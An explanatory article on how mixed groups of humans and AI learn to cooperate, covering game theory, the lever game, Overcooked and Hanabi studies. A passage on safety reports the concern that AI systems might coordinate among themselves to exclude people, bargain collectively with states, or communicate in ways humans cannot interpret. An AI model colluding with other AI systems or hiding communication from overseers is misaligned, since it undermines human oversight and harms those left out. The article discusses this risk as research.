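# How Mixed Groups of Humans and AI Learn to Cooperate, Compared with AI-Only Systems

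## Learning to cooperate when some of the learners are human

A mixed population is a group in which humans and AI systems both act and adapt to one another, such as human drivers and self-driving cars at the same junction. An AI-only system is a group of interacting AI systems in which no human acts, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or a set of programs that trade with each other. People may still own an AI-only system or be affected by it.

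Engineers who build every member of a group can train the members together until their behaviour fits. They cannot do this when some members are people, who bring habits and expectations from outside the training and change their behaviour once they see what the machines do. Learning to cooperate under those conditions is a problem for game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) as much as for machine learning. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed the name "Cooperative AI" for research that helps humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

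### Policies, equilibria and conventions

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can observe. "Stop at amber" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns a car's camera image into a steering angle. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Often a game has several equally good equilibria, and the group then needs a convention, which is one of these options that works because everyone expects it. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, but drivers need to know which one their country uses.

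Dafoe and colleagues point out that every equilibrium involves a prediction, because one driver's policy is the best reply to another's only if it fits what the other will actually do. The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify where that prediction comes from. Joint training can supply it in an AI-only system, but in a mixed population it has to come from experience, custom, talk or law.

### Coordination problems and mixed motives

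In a coordination problem, everyone wants the same outcome but may fail to reach it together. The textbook example is the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version used by Dafoe and colleagues, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare is worth 0, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. If a hunter thinks the other will join with probability p, the expected payoff from going after the stag is p − 1.2(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above about 0.55. A hunter who is less confident than that expects to do better by catching a hare, even though both hunters would prefer to share the stag.

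When motives are mixed, the players' interests only partly overlap. The hardest case is the social dilemma, in which each member gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives climate change as an example. Each nation's emissions make little difference, so each has a reason not to cut them and to hope that the others will cut theirs. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Dafoe and colleagues give, two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Defecting therefore earns a player 0.5 more, whatever the other player does.

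Baumann distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed and fear. The Stag Hunt involves only fear, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both. A machine that has proven reliable removes its human partner's fear but not their greed, and a machine that always cooperates is the easiest partner to exploit.

A designer who trains every player can remove the prisoner's dilemma by rewarding each program with the sum of the two payoffs. If that sum is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does and 0 when neither does, no program gains by defecting. The designer cannot change a person's payoffs this way, though courts, contracts and reputations can change them from outside. The method also fails in AI-only systems where rival owners each train their programs for their own profit, because those programs face the same dilemma as people.

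### Who trains whom

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went), and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in the same environment, and the results depend heavily on how engineers set up the training.

In centralised training, one learning process adjusts all the agents. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes two versions. In the first, a central controller keeps choosing every agent's moves after training. This soon becomes unmanageable, because ten agents with five possible moves each have nearly ten million joint moves. In the second, more common version, only the training is centralised, and each agent then acts alone on what it can observe. During training, a component called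 a critic scores the whole group's moves, and it may use the full state of the simulated world and every agent's action. Engineers remove the critic when they deploy the agents. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the dominant approach to cooperative problems. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the kinds of information that training may use but the agents will later lack. They include the other agents' policies, which nobody can supply when one of those agents is a person.

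In decentralised training, each agent learns by itself and treats the others as part of its surroundings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these surroundings keep changing because the other agents are learning too. A move that worked earlier may no longer work. The method works well enough in simple cooperative tasks, but in harder ones training can oscillate or never settle.

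Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, class the pairing of a trained AI system and an untrained human with decentralised learning, because the process that trains the AI system has no control over the human's beliefs and policies. This is correct but understates how much a human partner differs from a second program. Two programs that learn separately usually follow update rules that their designers know, and engineers can run them through a million practice games. A person follows no known update rule, will play perhaps a few dozen games, and starts with a lifetime of experience dealing with other people.

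### The two objectives

The contrast is easy to write down. Let J be the average reward that a pair of players earns together. A designer who controls both players, with policies m₁ and m₂, solves this problem:

> choose m₁ and m₂ together so that J(m₁, m₂) is as large as possible.

A designer who controls only the machine, with policy m, faces a human whose policy h depends on how the machine behaves:

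> choose m alone so that J(m, h(m)) is as large as possible, where h is unknown.

If h were known and fixed, the machine-only problem would in principle be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a machine with accurate predictions of what people will do need only learn the best reply to them. One way to get predictions is to train a human model, a program that imitates recorded human play, and let the machine practise with it. But the recordings show how people played with the partners they had at the time, which may be a poor guide to how the same people will play with a new kind of partner. Old recordings, however many there are, cannot show how h depends on m.

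Mixed motives complicate the formula further, because J then splits into separate payoffs for the human and the machine's owner. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should increase one payoff, the other, or a blend of both.

In chess or two-player poker, the gap between the objectives hardly matters. One player's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium policy guarantees a worst-case result against any opponent, human or not. Self-play, which trains an agent against or alongside copies of itself, could therefore produce superhuman players without researchers having to study how people play. AI research leaned towards such games for a long time. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, against 2 per cent in economics. Cooperative games offer no such worst-case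 guarantee, and a policy from an excellent equilibrium can be worthless with a partner who plays a different one.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, once. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. The nine levers have no labels, so the players cannot tell them apart.

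This is trivial for a designer who controls both players. Through self-play, the pair settles on one of the nine, say the fourth from the left in the program's memory, and collects 1 every time. The choice is a convention that training arrives at by accident, and it does no harm within the pair.

In cross-play, one agent from this pair is matched with an agent from a separate training run. The new partner has also settled on one of the nine levers, but the chance that it is the same one is 1 in 9, so the expected payoff falls from 1 to about 0.11. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the self-play agents earned the full 1 in training and failed completely with independently trained partners. If all the agents had chosen the odd lever, any two of them would have earned 0.9. But a method built to maximise the pair's own score will never settle on that lever. Hu and colleagues call the missing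 skill zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Several training methods, including their own, aim to teach it.

Now suppose the partner is a person who pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. The machine's expected payoff is 0.9q from the odd lever and (1 − q)/9 from any one of the others. The odd lever is better when 0.9q > (1 − q)/9, which simplifies to q > 1/9.1, or about 0.11.

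| Chance q that the person pulls the odd lever | Machine's expected payoff from the odd lever | Machine's expected payoff from one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

A person who picks a lever at random chooses the odd one with probability 0.10, just below the threshold. People therefore need to favour it only slightly more than chance for it to be the machine's best choice. A machine that wrongly counts on the odd lever loses at most 0.11, while one that wrongly avoids it can lose 0.9, so a cautious designer who knew nothing about q would pick the odd lever. But she would be guessing, and more practice rounds between two copies of a program would not help her, because they provide no data on how people choose.

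Economists have tested people in games very similar to this one. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) reports that when three options are worth 10 and a fourth is worth 9, people appear to choose the 9 most often. This makes sense if a player thinks of the three equal options as "any ten". Picking one of them gives a one-in-three chance of a match, worth 3.33 on average, while picking the 9 yields 9 if both players think alike.

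People do not always think alike, however. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes two earlier experiments with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, while players in Nottingham spread themselves about evenly over all five options. By the same calculation as before, the threshold in this game is about 0.22, so a machine should have picked the 9 in Amsterdam. In Nottingham, where q was near 0.20, it would have done very slightly better with one of the tens. The experimenters suspected that the other games in the Amsterdam sessions, which people could solve by looking for the odd one out, had made this a habit. If they were right, q depends on what people have just been doing, and the only way to know it is to measure it among the people in question.

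Real levers also have positions, colours and names, which Hu and colleagues deliberately left out. In informal trials that Bardsley and Ule recount, the economist Thomas Schelling found that strangers who had to meet in New York with no arrangement tended to name Grand Central Station. Similarly, a person facing the ten levers might choose the one on the far left. The machine should then compare 0.9q with the share of people who do that, but it can't work out that share from the game's mathematical properties. Hu and colleagues also assume that an unfamiliar partner comes from a process designed for first encounters, which isn't true of people. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) rigorously defines the problem of training machines for unfamiliar partners, partly so that researchers can discuss whether solving it would amount to coordinating with humans.

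In the one-round game, the person has no time to adapt. Suppose instead that the game is repeated, that half of all people start with the odd lever, and that everyone afterwards copies the machine's previous choice. A machine that stays on the odd lever earns 0.45 in the first round and 0.9 in each later one. A machine that stays on one of the other nine earns only 0.06 in the first round but 1 in each later one, so its total is higher if the game lasts at least five rounds. The best response to people's initial choices is then the wrong policy for the longer game, because people learn a better convention from the machine's choices. Real people may not copy the machine so readily, however, and it could take many rounds for them to switch to its lever.

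### How the comparison became a safety question

The distinction between human and machine partners is older than deep learning. Dafoe and colleagues credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with classifying cooperation problems in 1997, partly by the kind of agent involved. Critch and Krueger made the distinction a safety question in June 2020, in a report that examines twenty-nine research directions and the possible side effects of each. In discussing coordination among AI systems, they observe that methods that can include a human as one of the coordinating agents may be considerably safer in the long run than methods that exclude people. They add that the methods of the time did not seem well suited to including humans.

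The worry behind this work is that machines might coordinate too well. Critch and Krueger imagine AI systems that unexpectedly prove capable of collective bargaining with states or powerful companies, and they fear economies of AI systems that cooperate smoothly with each other and have no place for people. A method that works when one of the participants is human at least keeps it possible for people to take part.

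Critch and Krueger's report offers no experiment or formal model to support this conjecture. Its complaint about existing methods was also a little harsh, since researchers had already trained an agent alongside a model of a human in 2019, in the cooking game Overcooked. The complaint has held up better as a description of usual practice. Six years later, textbooks still call centralised training, which assumes control over every learner, the dominant approach. A more serious objection is that people may be excluded even when a method allows them to take part. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this when they discuss hierarchies of AI systems with human supervisors, where an institution might leave the humans out to gain speed or escape accountability.

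In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues published a broader survey that treats cooperation among humans, among machines, and between the two as settings with different dynamics. Machines can exchange far more information than people can, possibly in a language humans struggle to interpret. They can also come to depend on a narrow range of partner behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but had trouble with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

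### What to ask of each case

A comparison between a mixed population and an AI-only system should start with who learns. The machine may have stopped learning before it met a person, so that only the human adapts, or both may keep adjusting to each other. The source of the players' expectations matters just as much. In the lever example, they came from the training run, in which one designer controlled both players. When a person took the other lever, they came from what that person had learned from other people or from the previous task in the laboratory.

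Even when cooperation succeeds, who gains from it can vary. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in dealings with others, from that of a planner, who cares about the welfare of the whole population. For example, a trading agent can serve its owner well while causing problems for the market.

Cooperation may also exclude some of the people it affects. Two sellers whose programs keep prices high together are cooperating by any definition based only on the sellers, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

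## Training a partner for people in the game Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and a single score. Since 2019, researchers have used a simplified version to test whether a machine can work with a person it has never met. It is now the standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it.

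Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the research version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it.

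Both players receive the same points, so unlike in a social dilemma, neither can gain at the other's expense. Both can also see the whole kitchen. If two competent cooks still score badly together, one of them probably misjudged what the other was about to do.

The game has five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cook who has the ingredients from the cook who has the pots, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions the long way round, but they do better if they pass them across the counter. In Coordination Ring, they walk around a circular corridor and block each other unless they go the same way. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well,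 so the direction is a convention, like the choice among the nine identical levers in the lever game. Unlike players in that game, the cooks can see each other coming and try again.

### Copying a human cook

Carroll and colleagues wanted to train an AI by having it practise with something like a person. They first recruited people online to play with each other, and kept 12 to 17 recordings for each kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They then separated each recording by player to get a list of situations, each paired with the action the player took.

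They then described every situation with 64 numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion, the position of the other cook and the contents of the pots. A small neural network uses these numbers to give a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the actions that people really took. This technique, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats choosing an action as a classification problem, like labelling photographs, and does not represent why a person went for an onion.

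The human models sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a model act at random after three steps in the same place. They also made two human models for each kitchen, from separate sets of recordings. The machine practised with one, and they used the other, which they call the proxy human, only for testing. Otherwise a machine could have scored well just by learning the quirks of its practice partner.

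To train the machine, the researchers treated the human model as part of the kitchen. Whenever the machine acts, the program also draws an action from the human model and moves both cooks. Only the machine is learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. In the notation of the previous section, this replaces the unknown human policy h(m) with a fixed policy h taken from old recordings.

A machine that trained with a competent human model from the start often learned to stand by and let the model earn the points for both. Carroll and colleagues therefore started training with self-play and gradually shifted to the human model in every kitchen except Forced Coordination.

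### The 2019 results

The researchers compared this agent with two kinds of agent trained without any exposure to human play. One learned by self-play. The other came from a group of three agents that practised in all possible pairs, while the training program regularly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves. They did far worse with the proxy human, and struggled to match even the simple imitation model in the same role. The agent that had trained with a human model did much better. Some of the drop occurs because the proxy plays worse than the agents do. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the proxy to estimate the best score any partner could reach with it. The self-play agents also fell well short of that score, so the proxy's weaker play cannot explain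 the whole gap.

Sixty real people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, pairs of a person and this agent outscored pairs of people. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play) but smaller than in simulation.

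That figure excludes 41 games that Carroll and colleagues removed, some because the recordings were broken and others because the participants were uncooperative. Participants knew that their partner was an AI system, and many seem to have spent their time testing it, for example by standing in its way. With all games included, the lead over self-play just misses significance (p = 0.06), but the lead over the population-trained agent remains significant. Removing uncooperative players is reasonable for measuring coordination. But a machine in a real kitchen would also meet such people, so the result with all games included is arguably a better guide to how it would perform there.

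The recordings also show how self-play agents fail to coordinate with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, and it waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

### Fictitious co-play

Collecting human games is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could learn to cooperate with people without them. They argued that self-play fails because its agents meet too narrow a range of partners, and they proposed training an agent with a more varied set of AI partners.

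Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. They first train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they arrive at different conventions, such as circling the ring clockwise or anticlockwise. They save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners ranging from cooks that wander at random to experts. In the second stage, they freeze all 96 and train a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in each game. Because the frozen partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

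The poor cooks turned out to be essential, as this table of soups delivered per game shows.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with expert partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |

Giving the partners different kinds of neural network did not help further. Increasing the number of self-play agents in the pool from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human model from 8.4 to 10.6, but deliveries then stayed roughly level up to 128 agents.

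Strouse and colleagues then tested their fictitious co-play agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with rotating partners. People delivered more soups with this agent than with an agent trained with a human model, a population-trained agent or a self-play agent (p < 0.001 for each). Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup, averaging $6.74 in total, or a little over three soups a game across all partners. They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

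Participants clearly preferred the human-model agent to the population-trained agent, even though teams with either one delivered about the same number of soups. Practising with an imitation of a person may have made that agent more pleasant to work with in ways that the soup count did not measure.

### Are human data unnecessary?

In these kitchens, training with a large pool of varied machine partners gave better results than training with one imitation of a person. This doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues compared 96 machine partners with a single human model, so the test can't show whether the number of partners or their origin made the difference. They cite work in which training with several human models produced a more robust agent, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

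Their human model was also trained on less data, about 6,000 steps of one person's play in each kitchen, which was about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. This may not have mattered much, because the newer models scored higher than the older ones in three kitchens and lower in two. Still, it was not the strongest possible case for human data.

"Without human data" describes only how Strouse and colleagues trained the agent. They still used human data in a second human model, which they kept for testing, and its scores helped them choose which agents to test with people.

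Machine partners can supply variety and mistakes in place of recordings, but, as in the lever game, we can't learn from them how common each habit is among people. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) warn in *ConventionPlay* that people's leanings may differ substantially from those that emerge in training. They therefore sort the partners by convention and give each convention equal weight. This keeps accidents of training from determining the weights, but it assumes that people are evenly divided among the conventions, which may not be true. The pool will also lack any habit that no training run finds.

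Making soup is also a convenient task because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce a poor partner if the reward fits badly with how people approach a task. For example, a cook who cares about keeping the kitchen tidy or not being rushed would have to tell the designer.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues had also considered that the human model might have helped only because it led the agent into more varied situations. If so, self-play in many different kitchens might be enough to teach an agent general habits of cooperation. They thought this unlikely but proposed an experiment to test it.

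According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across a stream of computer-generated kitchens could prepare an agent for human partners. The choice of practice kitchens also matters. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), a program selects the kitchens during training. The trained agent did better with a human model in all five test kitchens when the program judged each practice kitchen by the pair's score than when it used regret, the usual measure, which is the gap between the score achieved and the best possible score.

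However, training in varied surroundings does not remove arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simpler game with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one. Agents that had practised with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When the positions and partners were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with a variety of both.

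Zhang and colleagues' method, cross-environment co-play, combines variety in partners with variety in kitchens. Like fictitious co-play, it starts by training a set of self-play agents and saving each one early, midway and late in training, but every agent practises across thousands of generated kitchens. A new agent then practises with 18 of these frozen partners, also across many kitchens. An earlier attempt by Jha and colleagues to combine both kinds of variety had not worked well. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent must predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can't do accurately without anticipating its partner's actions. When they removed this task, scores with unfamiliar machine partners fell clearly.

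The agent's internal state came to reflect how skilled its partner was, and its behaviour changed accordingly. In Coordination Ring, for example, the agent may be holding an onion when one pot needs one more onion and a closer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the closer pot, since the partner will probably add the last onion. With a beginner, it tends to fill the pot that needs only one, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

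Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety without building new kitchens. They block a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, by subtracting points from the practice partners whenever they come close to it. The partners learn to work around the blocked state, and blocking different states teaches them different detours. The main agent, which doesn't know what is blocked, practises with these partners and with copies of itself. Over time, the program blocks fewer of the states that the task depends on, such as picking up a dish.

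### Scores with machines, human models and people

Kang and colleagues report the most complete set of scores with machine partners. Each pair below gives the score with a partner from the same training run, then the cross-play score. Each soup is worth 20 points.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
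| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, two self-play agents from the same run deliver about 14 soups, while two from different runs deliver two. Agents trained with fictitious co-play score lower with a partner from the same run, but they do no worse with one from a different run. Training in varied kitchens looks less effective here than in earlier work, since it scores below fictitious co-play in three of the four kitchens. However, Kang and colleagues used only five types of practice kitchen, all based on the standard ones, so this may not have been a full test of the method.

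In Zhang and colleagues' own cross-play tests, their combined method had the highest average score across the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of its rivals had trained separately on each. In 100 further generated kitchens, the agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed, and the combined method beat self-play in varied kitchens.

With human models as partners, the combined method again came first on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and state blocking came first in all five kitchens in Kang and colleagues' tests.

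Both teams then tested their agents with people. Zhang and colleagues had 73 participants each play one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method scored highest in both kitchens, and participants rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play with seven agents in all five kitchens. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, with the fewest collisions per soup.

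In all four studies that tested agents with both human models and people, the same agent did best with both. In Strouse and colleagues' study, the rest of the ranking was also the same, with fictitious co-play ahead of the human-model agent and self-play last. An agent's score with copies of itself predicts its performance with people much less well. Self-play agents score very well with their own copies but did worst with Strouse and colleagues' participants.

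This agreement is limited evidence because researchers usually check methods against a human model before choosing which ones to test with people. A method that worked well with people but not with the model might never be tested with people. The models also come from a narrow set of data. Both 2026 teams built theirs from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues' test models use only three to five recordings per kitchen.

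It's also too early to name a best method. Each 2026 team found its own method best, and neither tested the other's. Neither included an agent trained with a 2019-style imitation model, so we know little more about whether human data would still help than we did after Strouse and colleagues' study.

### Five kitchens and people who adapt

Most of these results come from the same five small kitchens. Zhang and colleagues went furthest beyond these by generating 100 kitchens, but they tested those only with machine partners. The game also has a single recipe, and both cooks can see everything. Zhang and colleagues point to newer versions with hidden information as a harder test.

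A deeper limitation of the human models is that they don't learn. Carroll and colleagues saw people work out an agent's habits within a single game. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup along the same path, even with a person standing in the way, and people learned to step aside. The researchers suspect this is why self-play did less badly with people than with the proxy human. A pair can therefore get a respectable joint score even when the person does all the adapting. The later studies report collisions and participants' ratings, which reveal some of this imbalance.

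The later studies mostly measure first encounters, so it is unknown how far people would adapt to one agent over a longer time, as they might with a real kitchen robot. Strouse and colleagues changed the partner after every game, and participants in both 2026 studies played with each method only once per kitchen.

Sriraman and colleagues argue that training with frozen partners produces agents that only follow. Because these partners cannot change, an agent gains nothing in training by trying to lead them to a better convention, and it will go along with a poor one indefinitely. In Counter Circuit, such an agent might keep carrying onions the long way round even if its human partner would happily switch to passing them over the counter.

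They instead add practice partners that can follow some conventions but not others, so the agent learns to find out what its partner can do before deciding whether to lead. In an early version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues tested this with only machine partners, in a repeated matching game and a game where two players must meet at one of several landmarks.

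## Unspoken conventions in the card game Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own. They have to learn about their own cards from one another, and they can give only a limited number of short hints. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, Hanabi players also have to work out why a partner made a move, because they can often infer more from the reason than from the move alone.

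In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI research. They argued that people succeed at it by imagining what their partners know and intend, which the learning programs of the time did poorly.

### The rules, and what a hint leaves out

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players together build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

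On her turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or gives a hint. If the card she plays is the next one of its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, she names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and each discard restores one. If the team loses its third life, the game ends and the score is zero.

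Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Even though one hint can cover several cards, this is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they want to play, so they use hints sparingly. Suppose the red stack is empty and your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. Taken literally, this means it could be any red card, but your partner would have had little reason to use a scarce hint on it unless you could play it. You conclude that it is the red 1. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason this way in their first game.

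Experienced players use a more elaborate move called the finesse. For example, in a three-player game, the red stack may be empty and the white 2 the only playable 2. The first player tells the third that she holds a 2. It is the red 2, but she will probably assume it is the white one and play it. The second player foresees this mistake and considers why the first player would cause it. The only sensible explanation is that the second player holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and should play it before her turn. If he does, the players have used a single token to get two cards onto the table.

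### Private codes

Self-play also produces conventions, but often no outsider could guess them. Bard and colleagues trained many agents separately and picked the ten best for the two-player game. Each scored at least 20 points with a copy of itself. When the researchers paired these agents with each other, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy.

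The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to signal that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Bard and colleagues also paired learned agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. SmartBot crashed because the learned agents made moves that it assumed no partner would make.

Agents trained with a different algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy in every run. They mostly hinted ranks to show that the newest card was playable. Agents from different runs would presumably cooperate well because they share a training method, but that doesn't help a person who has to play with them.

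### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues, who devised the lever game, developed a training method called Other-Play to remove such codes. It relies on the fact that Hanabi's colours, like the nine identical levers, are interchangeable. If someone swapped red and blue throughout the deck, nothing about the game would change. Self-play maximises J(m₁, m₂), the pair's average reward. With r standing for a relabelling of the colours, Other-Play has a different objective:

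> choose m₁ and m₂ together so that the average of J(m₁, r(m₂)) over all relabellings r is as large as possible.

Each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling in every training game. Suppose an agent starts using red hints to mean "play your second card". Its partner may see the hint as green in one game and yellow in the next, so the code doesn't work and training doesn't reinforce it. A rule such as "play the card I give a colour hint about" means the same thing under every relabelling, so agents can keep using it.

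Hu and colleagues tested the method with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, discardable or unknown. These are the average scores:

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
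| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced performance with the training partner and greatly improved it with other partners. The prediction task alone helped even more, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They knew Hanabi but weren't experts. With the Other-Play agent they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Both averages count the points the team had before losing its last life, so they would be lower under the published rules. Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary, but a year later *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) still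 described it as the best documented score with people.

Unlike self-play agents that fail with every unfamiliar partner, the one in this test averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used for training. People still lost most of their games with it, so a good cross-play score with other AI agents doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

Relabelling the colours also leaves some codes intact. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The designer also has to tell the program which parts of the game are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding these symmetries by computer is hard. They instead trained agents in levels, with each agent learning to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this earlier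 and got no more than about 2.5 points in cross-play at any of five levels. By training all the levels together, Cui and colleagues reached competitive scores, including with a bot designed to play like a person.

### Off-belief learning

A code works only if the receiver infers something from the sender's choice. Hu and several of the same researchers built on this in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari explain in *The Convention Gap* (2026) that an agent trained this way interprets past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, but expects future moves to follow the policy it is learning.

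For a level-1 agent, the fixed policy picks legal moves at random. A random player has no reason to name one colour rather than another, so the agent learns from a red hint only which of its cards are red. It can still play reasonably well. For example, if the red 2 and the green 2 are both on the table, it can safely play a card that must be either a red 3 or a green 3.

A level-2 agent uses level 1 as its fixed policy. Level-1 agents tend to give hints that make it more likely their partner will have a card to play, and level-2 agents learn to interpret hints accordingly. Each further level builds on the one below. The conventions therefore develop from the literal use of hints rather than from accidents early in training, so separate training runs should end up with similar ones.

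In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tested how well the released agents play together. Two level-1 agents averaged 21.1 points, and two level-5 agents averaged 24.2. When they paired agents from different levels between 2 and 5, using every combination of five training runs per level, the averages were between 22.8 and 23.8.

However, a level-1 agent paired with a level-5 agent scored an average of 19.3, less than two level-1 agents scored together. The level-5 agent takes a colour hint as a signal to play the card, but a level-1 partner often gives such hints for other reasons. When the level-5 agent played a card straight after a colour hint from this partner, it failed 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent when paired with a copy of itself.

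### Which partner people prefer

In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared learned and rule-based agents as partners for people in Hanabi. According to Fukushima and colleagues, the teams scored similarly, but people preferred the rule-based agents.

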